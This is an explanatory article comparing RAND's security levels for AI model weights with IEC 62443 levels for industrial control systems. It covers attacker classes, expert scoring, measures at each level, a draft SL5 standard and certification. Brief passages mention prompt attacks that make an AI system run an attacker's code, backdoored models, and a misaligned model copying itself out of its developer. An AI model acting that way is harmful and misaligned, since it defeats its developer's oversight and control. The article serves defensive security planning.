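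| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | As OC4, plus access built up over decades |

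Attackers in the first three classes start with no access to the target, except for the insiders in OC3. These insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge, have much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

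The OC classes describe operations, so a capable hacker group's random attacks fall in OC2 and its serious efforts in OC3. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Names such as "cybercrime syndicates" are examples, and the definition takes precedence if they conflict.

The budgets can understate an attacker's strength. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries in some countries. Most of its strength comes from tools and access that the agency already paid for. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by what an attack would cost from scratch, since a state can reuse its tools.

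RAND also assumes that each class can do everything the classes below it can. It acknowledges that real attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff and access, and that a single scale simplifies these differences. It advises readers who expect an attacker that doesn't fit any class to pick the closest one and adjust the defences.

### Thirty-eight ways to get at the weights

The report lists 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories.

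| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the company hasn't patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code |
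| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from a computer |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these attack vectors have been used in real attacks. The team included a vector if it found a successful real attack, if several experts said secret ones had occurred, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work.

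RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 from leading AI companies, six from the information security industry, six from national security agencies, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how likely each attacker class was to succeed with each attack vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them the provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. It discarded estimates that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a class couldn't do something it had already done.

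The final scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which RAND calls a "center of mass." Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, so some scores may reflect only a few people's views.

### One attack through all five classes

For example, one of the 38 vectors is finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has discovered.

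| Class | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | 2 | 20–40% |
| OC3 | 4 | 60–80% |
| OC4 | 5 | More than 80% |
| OC5 | 5 | More than 80% |

A score of 3 means 40–60%. An amateur with a few days will rarely find such a flaw, while ten professionals with several months usually will. OC4 and OC5 get the same score, although an OC5 operation is surely better at this. Their scores differ on another vector, ready access to many zero-days, where OC1 to OC5 score 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

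These chances are for one operation against an average technology company with only RAND SL1 security, and they account for the attacker's willingness to use the method. Success means getting closer to the weights, so an 80% chance of exploiting a zero-day isn't an 80% chance of stealing the model. The report is inconsistent about which attacker the chances describe. A note under the table of scores refers to an arbitrary member of the class, but the accompanying explanation refers to the member best able to carry out the attack. For OC3, which contains both insiders and outside gangs, these two definitions could give quite different numbers.

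The scores then help to decide where each defence belongs. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores more than 1. Defences against individual zero-days therefore start at RAND SL2, and defences against zero-days in large numbers start at RAND SL3. Across the whole table, the rule gives this distribution:

| Level where defences should start | Number of vectors |
|---|---|
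| RAND SL1 | 10 |
| RAND SL2 | 5 |
| RAND SL3 | 14 |
| RAND SL4 | 8 |
| RAND SL5 | 1 |

A military takeover is the only vector that first becomes feasible at OC5, so the rule alone would add hardly anything at RAND SL5. The SL5 benchmark still has a long list of new measures, which make sense because OC5 attackers are better at many of the older methods. For example, the score for getting an agent hired rises from 3 at OC4 to 5 at OC5. But the rule doesn't determine how much stronger a defence has to be when a score rises, so RAND had to rely on the experts for that.

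Treating a score of 1 as infeasible is also risky when many people try. Suppose ten amateurs attack the same company and each has a 15% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the cut-off doesn't account for this.

### RAND SL1 to SL5

Each level corresponds to the operational capacity with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of these measures.

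| Level | Should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular updates, basic staff training |
| RAND SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, monitoring of copies, external security reviews |
| RAND SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights, interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
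| RAND SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on output, encryption of the weights during use, specialised hardware at every external interface, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| RAND SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret information, eight layers |

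RAND words the highest level more cautiously than the others. It says that a system at RAND SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and that someone could "plausibly" claim this of a system at RAND SL5.

The main task at RAND SL2 is to apply ordinary good practice everywhere, because one forgotten server can defeat the other protections. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company that stops at that level.

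RAND SL3 assumes that the attacker has something the defenders didn't expect, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. Its main response is to reduce what can be attacked. Few people may access the weights, and they do so through software that lets them use the model without reading the file. A researcher could send the model questions or run an approved experiment but couldn't copy the weights to a memory stick. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team access to the design and code.

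From RAND SL4 onwards, the company no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. A physical device that limits output, for example, can slow theft even if the thief controls every computer behind it. Over a network connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights in about four and a half hours. If the device lets only 100 kilobytes per second leave the storage system, the same copy takes 231 days.

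The limit also applies to legitimate answers. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so this device would let through about 16 a second. That may be enough for a research team, but a popular chatbot would need a much higher limit or many such devices, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

RAND SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights while the model is running. In 2024 the technology wasn't yet ready for everyday use with large models, but the experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step.

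RAND considered RAND SL5 unachievable at the time. Apart from the copies in production use, the weights would be kept on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff couldn't leave the room with large amounts of data. A model that serves customers over the internet can't be fully isolated, so RAND called for new hardware built to protect running models. It thought companies would probably also need help from national security agencies.

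### How certain the benchmarks are

RAND describes its lists as rough estimates of the minimum a company needs. It says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects they will need correction. It gives no probability that a company with every RAND SL3 measure would withstand an OC3 attack.

The experts agreed less about how to stop stronger attackers. They largely agreed on the measures for RAND SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of RAND SL3. For the top two levels, some thought the RAND SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because they disagreed so widely, the lists for RAND SL4 and SL5 are better read as a starting point for design than as evidence that a system is safe.

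Experts disagreed about two measures that affect daily work. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on output, which supporters thought would prevent theft without much inconvenience, and opponents thought would fail to stop thieves and seriously hamper legitimate use. Whether output limits are worthwhile probably depends on whether the model serves a few researchers or the public.

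RAND thinks its estimates may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a list based on public cases would miss the best methods. Their claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and people who work on secret threats may overestimate them.

The report's counts also vary slightly. The conclusion mentions 31 experts instead of 32. The number of vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers is eight in the main text, "about a dozen" in an introductory summary, and nine in the table. These differences don't change the levels, but they are a reminder that the scores aren't precise measurements.

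The report cites IEC 62443, along with standards for cryptographic modules and the software supply chain, as an example of a narrower framework that may favour clarity and concreteness over flexibility. RAND places its own benchmarks closer to this approach than to general frameworks that let each organisation define its own requirements. But the report doesn't list IEC 62443 among the frameworks it drew on, or indicate that its levels were modelled on the industrial ones.

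### A standard for the highest level

RAND said that some of its SL5 measures could take years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to start early enough that they can adopt SL5 if they choose to. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company put it in place within six months of deciding to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, meaning it adds instructions to existing entries. It covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, including 11 on systems and communications and 9 on the supply chain.

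All 43 measures, in areas such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, were chosen because they take a long time to prepare. A company that implemented all of them would still need many others to reach RAND SL5.

The draft is written for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could disconnect the model from the internet. This removes part of the difficulty RAND saw in 2024, though not for a company that wants to sell its best model to the public.

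The design has several layers:

- **The SL5 network** has no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.
- **Weight enclaves** inside this network hold the models. They run only tested and signed code, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave. Each enclave sits in one building.
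- **The buildings** follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against leaking signals and double doors that let people through one group at a time.
- **The AI chips** protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
- **The staff** fall into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present.

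The limit on outgoing data is a problem for developers who want to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly over a network, so anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible and ask for other solutions. They leave the limit itself open, since it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft may take.

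The chips the draft requires don't exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist attackers who can physically open the hardware. Chip makers need years to add these protections, so developers have to ask for them during the design phase.

Staff vetting may be the weakest part. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers a better than 80% chance of placing an agent in an ordinary technology company, and the same chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion. A private employer can interview an applicant's references and search records it can lawfully access, but it can't check what an intelligence agency knows about the applicant. The draft calls private vetting inherently limited and suggests that companies may need government involvement. Requiring two people for important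 actions helps against a single agent but not against two working together.

The draft also makes the company's own security chief responsible for approving its protected facilities. Thiergart and colleagues are right to list this among their open questions, because a security chief who has spent a lot of money on a building has little reason to refuse to approve it.

Besides theft, the standard aims to prevent tampering and outages, and to protect research software and the data that goes in and out of a model. It treats a misaligned model that might try to copy itself out of the company as a form of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

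Other proposals use the same vocabulary. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, recommends voluntary NIST standards with levels called "SL4 Integrity Protections" and "SL5 Integrity Protections", which would protect models against tampering by RAND's top two classes of attacker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest level. NIST is developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, so developers may eventually have two sets of additions to the same catalogue.

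### From weights to research ideas

A rival doesn't need the weights if it can learn how to train an equally good model. In July 2026, RAND published a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year.

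Ideas are harder to protect than weights. At the limit of 100 kilobytes per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 231 days, but two pages of notes would get through in a fraction of a second. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The new report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 report, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher into a revealing conversation, and learning secrets from former employees. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are cumulative and use the same attacker classes as the 2024 report. Each also assumes that the company has the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding level.

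| Level | Examples of measures added for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation of compartments, shielded and soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
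| ISL5 | No one works in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compartments are the main defence, because a spy who reaches one learns only part of the method. They also hinder research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from different teams. At ISL5 the company would have to organise its work so that hardly anyone needs to combine ideas across teams. A developer that did this might lose more from slower progress than from theft, at least if its ideas stay valuable for only a few months.

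Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to the developer to decide which ideas deserve protection, and accept that it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Some insights can be inferred from stolen weights, so protecting the weights also protects part of the research.

The evidence is thinner than in 2024. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined these into scores on a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed. Views on physical security differed by profession. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

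### The attackers that developers and the EU name

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. RAND noted in 2024 that these frameworks often defined security by the attackers a developer must resist but hadn't yet set out concrete measures. It offered its benchmarks as a rough blueprint.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security in line with RAND SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and RAND SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

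Anthropic uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASL). It first applied the ASL-3 security standard to a model in May 2025. Its policy at the time listed criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders among the attackers to resist. It excluded states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that handle the weights. RAND SL3, by contrast, covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND SL3.

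The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must set a "security goal", in which they state which attackers their measures should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft set RAND SL3 as the minimum, but the final code doesn't require a RAND level.

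Dropping the level gives companies more freedom and makes their goals harder to compare. One signatory may take "insiders" to mean a careless contractor, and another a chief scientist blackmailed by a foreign agency. A reference to OC3 would have removed most of this ambiguity, since OC3's definition specifies the outside team's budget and the insider's access.

### Where developers stand

No developer seems to have published an independent test of which RAND level it meets. The available statements are general and come from people who advise the industry or work with it.

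In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that organisations had already put many of the listed measures in place, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower insight levels. Both reports rely on interviews and workshops, and neither rates a company by name or describes an inspection.

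Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. RAND SL2 requires companies to store weights only on servers, so a developer with a copy of its best model on a laptop would fail to meet even SL2, however well it guarded its data centres. Thiergart works closely with security staff from the leading developers and is in a good position to know, but the talk doesn't name the companies.

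Like plant owners, AI companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, but they could publish the result of a test. RAND's definition of OC3 comes close to describing one, in which a team of ten experienced professionals would have several months, $1 million and no initial access, and a second team would start with a senior researcher's account. The outside team's budget would be little more than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. If neither team got the weights, the company's claim to RAND SL3 would have better support than any checklist can provide, though a single test could miss a route that a real attacker would find.

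## The industrial and AI security levels compared

Both scales call their steps SL1, SL2 and so on, but the same number usually refers to different attackers. Nobody seems to have published a level-by-level comparison. RAND's 2024 report mentions IEC 62443 as an example of a concrete framework but doesn't relate the two sets of levels. The matches in this table are therefore judgements based on comparing the definitions.

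| IEC level | Nearest RAND level | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| IEC SL1: accidents and casual misuse | None | – |
| IEC SL2: simple means, low resources, generic skills | RAND SL1 and SL2 | Fairly good |
| IEC SL3: sophisticated means, moderate resources, control system skills | RAND SL3 | Good for criminal groups, poor for insiders |
| IEC SL4: sophisticated means, extended resources, high motivation | RAND SL4 and SL5 | Good, but IEC doesn't separate the two |

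IEC SL1 has no counterpart among RAND's security levels because even RAND's weakest attackers, the amateurs of OC1, are trying to break in. RAND still recommends measures against carelessness, such as staff training.

IEC SL2 covers roughly the first two RAND levels. OC1 and OC2 both describe one person with at most $10,000, which fits "low resources", and opportunistic attacks fit "low motivation". The professional in OC2 may use more than simple means, so RAND SL2 probably belongs near the upper end of IEC SL2.

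Suppliers' summaries of IEC 62443 support the upper matches. Schneider Electric gives a hacker group as an example of moderate resources and multidisciplinary teams as an example of extended resources, much like OC3 and OC4. The glossary entry *IEC 62443*, from the software company itemis, puts organised attackers at IEC SL3 and state-level attackers at IEC SL4. But Schneider lists cybercrime at IEC SL2, while RAND puts crime syndicates in OC3, so the lower boundary of IEC SL3 is uncertain.

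The OC scale ranks attackers by resources, so insiders fit badly in OC3 alongside far richer syndicates. But an assessor still knows where to place them, whereas the bleach plant's dismissed engineer matches no IEC level.

SL4, the highest IEC level, doesn't specify how large an operation a system must resist. Stuxnet fits IEC SL4. On RAND's scale, an assessor would also have to decide whether Stuxnet was one of the hundred or more operations a leading state can run each year or one of its few top priorities. It was probably a top priority. An engineer who moves from an industrial plant to an AI company and asks for "SL4" may think it is the highest level, but RAND's scale has one above it.

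RAND also classifies operations and has no separate rating for motivation. The 2023 attack on American water controllers, which matches no IEC level, would therefore be OC1 or OC2. That rating describes the attack well, but a water utility still has to consider what the same group could do with more effort.

### Stated budgets and verbal descriptions

RAND's figures make the distance between its classes visible. Suppose "several" and "years" both mean three. One person would then need the following time to do the same amount of work:

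| Class | Work by one person |
|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 days |
| OC2 | 3 weeks |
| OC3 | 2½ years |
| OC4 | 100 years |
| OC5 | 3,000 years |

Each of the last three steps between the AI security levels multiplies the work by 30 to 43. IEC 62443 does not quantify the step from "moderate" to "extended" resources, so it could be a factor of two or a thousand.

Two assessors who disagree about an attacker can therefore settle the disagreement on RAND's scale by estimating the attacker's staff and money. The result can still be crude, because the classes, as RAND describes them, are thresholds along a continuum. For example, three people with $50,000 exceed the limits of OC2, so they fall in OC3 with a syndicate that has 20 times their budget.

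Advances in technology also affect RAND's figures and IEC 62443's wording differently. If AI tools let one person do the work of ten, the definition of OC2 stays the same but the attackers it covers become more dangerous, so RAND has to move measures to lower levels. In IEC 62443, the meaning of "simple means" can change without anyone editing the standard.

### One level for an asset, seven for a zone

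The bleach plant's controllers have the target (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), which includes little protection for the recipe because nobody wants to steal it. An AI developer instead sets one RAND level for its model weights, wherever they are. RAND considered five environments for the weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

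A single security level suits theft because a thief needs only one route. RAND points out that extra protection against malicious code doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery or a break-in. A plant has to prevent several kinds of accident, and learning its recipe doesn't help an attacker cause most of them.

The drawback of a single level is that it doesn't show partial success. A developer that has every RAND SL4 measure except the limits on outgoing data has no short way to say so.

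The AI security levels are also becoming a vector, now that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added separate levels for research insights. This vector has one entry per asset, while the IEC 62443 vector has one per security function.

The draft SL5 standard also has something like zones, with stricter rules for code inside the weight enclaves than elsewhere on the isolated network. But it doesn't give each zone its own level, and every site must meet all the SL5 requirements that apply to it.

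### Physical harm and theft

For control systems, IEC 62443 emphasizes availability, protection of the plant, continued operation even in a degraded mode, and quick response. The upper RAND levels put confidentiality ahead of availability. RAND SL4 places preventing leaks above the company's other goals, and SL5 bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to find a critical fault.

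RAND SL5 also includes an "irrecoverable key policy", under which nobody can recover a lost key or get in without it. A lost key could cause a very expensive outage at a weight store, and at the bleach plant it could keep an operator from closing the chlorine valve. So a plant can't become safer just by adopting the RAND SL5 list.

Defenders also have different amounts of time to respond to the two kinds of damage. At the smaller Polish heating plant, attackers had already stopped the turbine when operators stepped in and kept the heat on. A developer can't recall a stolen copy, so it has to notice the theft before the copying finishes. Limits on outgoing data give it more time to do so.

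The contrast isn't absolute. The SL5 draft also covers tampering and outages, and Thiergart and colleagues think hostile states have strong incentives to stop rivals from having advanced models.

### Who sets the target

In both fields, the organisation that pays for the protection also decides how much it needs. Under IEC 62443, an asset owner derives the target security level from a risk assessment of the site. RAND doesn't specify which models need which level, so developers' own safety frameworks link the level to what a model can do. In the SL5 draft, the developer decides which capabilities make a model sensitive enough for RAND SL5.

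RAND warned that when general security frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, the results can differ widely, which matters most when a breach would harm the public. IEC 62443 only partly avoids this problem. Its lists of requirements are concrete, but organisations can choose their target security level about as freely as under the frameworks RAND criticises.

Basing a model's security target on its capability means basing it on consequence, as River Caudle wants for industrial plants, because a thief can cause more harm with a more capable model. The developer then uses the attacker classes to choose its defences. This order, with consequences considered before attackers, also suits plants where an attack could kill people.

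This order is harder to follow for AI models because they change faster than industrial plants. The bleach plant may store the same amount of chlorine for 20 years. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and the next model may cross a threshold a few months later. A suitable building takes years to construct, so the developer must prepare for models that don't exist yet. RAND mentions the option of protecting potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them.

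### The same function at different levels

The IEC lists contain functions that equipment must have, while RAND's lists also cover the organisation. At RAND SL4, for example, the company vets its investors and employs security staff with experience of intelligence agencies. IEC 62443 covers staff and procedures separately from its security levels. A supplier can therefore sell a controller that meets IEC SL3, whereas a server can't meet RAND SL3 by itself because that level also depends on the organisation running it.

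Some of RAND's entries are also too vague to check. One measure at RAND SL4 is "General increased capacity (compared with SL3)" in the security team, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has it.

Where the lists do overlap, they often place the same function at different levels.

| Function | IEC level | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Screens lock when nobody uses them | SL1 | SL1 |
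| Limits on shared accounts | SL2 | SL1 |
| Second login factor | SL3 for untrusted networks, SL4 for all | SL1 |
| Approval by more than one person | SL4 | SL3 |
| Special protection for stored logs | SL4 | SL4 |

RAND calls for a second login factor even against an amateur with $1,000. The IEC committee required it only from the level meant for attackers with moderate resources and control system skills. Differences between the attackers in the two fields can't explain a gap this large, since a stolen password is just as useful to an amateur in either field.

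Cost and safety better explain the difference between the IEC and RAND lists. A company can add a second factor to its office logins within days, but an old controller may not support one, and a slow login can be dangerous in an emergency. Both lists therefore probably reflect what is practical as well as what stops a given attacker. A developer that tried to reach RAND SL3 by buying IEC SL3 equipment could end up without two-person approval.

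### Certificates

IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. ISASecure's scheme for running plants took effect on 17 February 2026, according to its *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*. The trade blog post *Fully accredited cyber certification for security consultant* (2026) reports that the scheme had its first accredited certification body, Perseus Information Security Consulting, by June.

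No comparable scheme seems to exist for the RAND levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a leading AI developer's regulatory proposal, which relies on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. The institute suggests a government could assess developers faster and more independently, because there are only about five leading ones.

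That argument is strong because a private assessor with five possible clients would risk losing much of its business by failing one, and government agencies know more about the attackers in OC4 and OC5. But developers may not want to show their defences to a state that could exploit them. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets inside their own country.

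For now, a plant owner can show an outsider's certificate, while a developer can offer only its own account.

### What a paid attack would add

Both schemes infer from a list of measures that a system can resist a certain attacker, and nobody has published a test of that inference for either one. Laboratories confirm the functions that IEC 62443 requires, but there is little evidence for which functions belong at which level. Expert scores support RAND's lists, but no outsider confirms that a developer has the measures.

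RAND's lists include test attacks, from those by the outside team at RAND SL3 to automated and manual attempts to steal the weights at RAND SL4. But RAND lists these tests as measures to carry out and sets no pass mark, so a company whose testers stole the weights every year would still have the measure in place.

Teams with the budget from the definition would provide a pass mark. RAND SL3 means that a system "can likely thwart" an OC3 operation. Suppose *n* teams of that size attack independently and all fail. The developer can then be 95% confident that the chance of success for such a team is below

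1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Teams that failed | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

One failed attack therefore proves very little. If "likely" means more than half the time, five attacks must fail, at a cost to the developer of up to $5 million. The calculation assumes that the teams are as good as real attackers and work independently, but teams that learned the same methods will probably miss the same openings.

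A single successful attack is more informative, because it reveals a route that the developer can close.

Hired testers also can't do everything that criminals do. They can offer an employee a fake bribe, but they can't threaten the employee's family. At OC4, a developer could pay 100 people for a year but couldn't give them a state's legal cover or its access to communications networks. So realistic tests are feasible up to RAND SL3, but above that level tests can only find weaknesses.

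Testers could apply RAND's numbers to IEC 62443. A test of IEC SL2 might use one general hacker with several weeks and $10,000, and a test of IEC SL3 might use ten professionals, some of whom know control systems, with $1 million. The testers would have to attack a copy of the plant, since a successful attack on the real one could release chlorine.

### A weight store described both ways

Suppose an AI developer keeps a 2-terabyte model on storage servers in a guarded room. Researchers can send the model questions but can't open the model file. The developer expects attacks from crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, so it aims for RAND SL3.

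In IEC terms the store is a zone, and a reasonable target is (3,3,3,3,3,3,1). Confidentiality gets a 3 because theft is the main worry. Response to events also gets a 3, because an alarm is useful only while the copying is going on. Availability gets a 1 because the researchers can wait a day for the model.

| Matter | IEC vector (3,3,3,3,3,3,1) | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the attack | "Moderate" resources | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider |
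| Copies stored elsewhere | Outside this zone | Central management of all weight storage |
| Approval by several people | Only if use control rises to 4 | Included |
| Copying the model's abilities through its answers | Not covered | Limits on the number of queries per account |
| Insider threat programme | Outside the security levels | Included |
| Tampering with the weights | 3 for integrity | Outside the aim of the level |
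| Tolerance for outages | 1 for availability | Not specified |
| Planned or actually reached | Separate target and achieved levels | The same label for both |

The last row matters when a developer makes a public claim, because "We are at RAND SL3" can refer to a plan, to what the equipment can do or to how staff use it today. IEC 62443 has a separate term for each.

Even an IEC vector of (4,4,4,4,4,4,4) would lack two important measures of RAND SL4, the output limits and the encryption of weights during use. Restricted data flow controls which connections may carry data but not how much may leave, and confidentiality covers data in storage and on the network but not in a chip that is running the model.

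The RAND level describes this store better because it addresses the theft the developer fears most. The developer can add IEC's integrity and availability entries if it also worries about sabotage.

### The data centre's power and cooling

An attacker who switches off the cooling can stop the model without stealing anything. The AI security levels mostly treat such equipment as a way for spies to get in. RAND SL3 extends supply chain checks to the air conditioners. Thiergart and colleagues' building rules in the SL5 draft require that ducts leave no gaps in the walls and that nobody can read signals from the power line.

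IEC 62443 applies directly to this equipment, because pumps, chillers and switchgear run a physical process under the command of controllers and so form an industrial automation and control system by the standard's definition. Anderson, of the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, quotes ISA's managing director as saying that ISASecure certification covers building management technology. ABB's *ISA/IEC 62443 cyber security standard confirms protection integral to development* reports part 4-1 certificates for nine sites that develop products such as circuit breakers and backup power supplies. Neither source discusses AI data centres, but those data centres use the same kinds of equipment.

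The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, warns in *Operation Technology Security* that data centre control systems often lack basic functions such as modern authentication. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that compromising cooling, fire suppression or access control could shut down all the computers in a centre.

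O'Brien (2025), in *OT security*, counted 88 published flaws in data centre control products from four large suppliers between December 2024 and August 2025. He calls this a 13% increase from the 78 found in the previous 12 months. But the newer period covers only nine months, so the monthly rate rose by about half. Some of the flaws could let an attacker change set points, as at the bleach plant.

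A developer that fears sabotage by skilled attackers might give the cooling zone a target of (3,3,3,1,3,2,3). Compared with the weight store, confidentiality falls from 3 to 1 and availability rises from 1 to 3, because few people care what the water temperature is but the servers can't run for long without cooling.

The two zones also need to be separated from each other. O'Brien considers it no longer practical to isolate control systems completely, because they exchange data with other management software. A weight store at RAND SL5 can't have such a connection. The developer can avoid connecting the two zones by giving the cooling system its own temperature probes in the server room, so that it needs no data from the servers.

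Many developers couldn't get a site certificate for the cooling themselves. ISASecure accepts only asset owners who are fully accountable for all the hardware and software in the system. If a developer rents space in a data centre, the landlord would have to apply.
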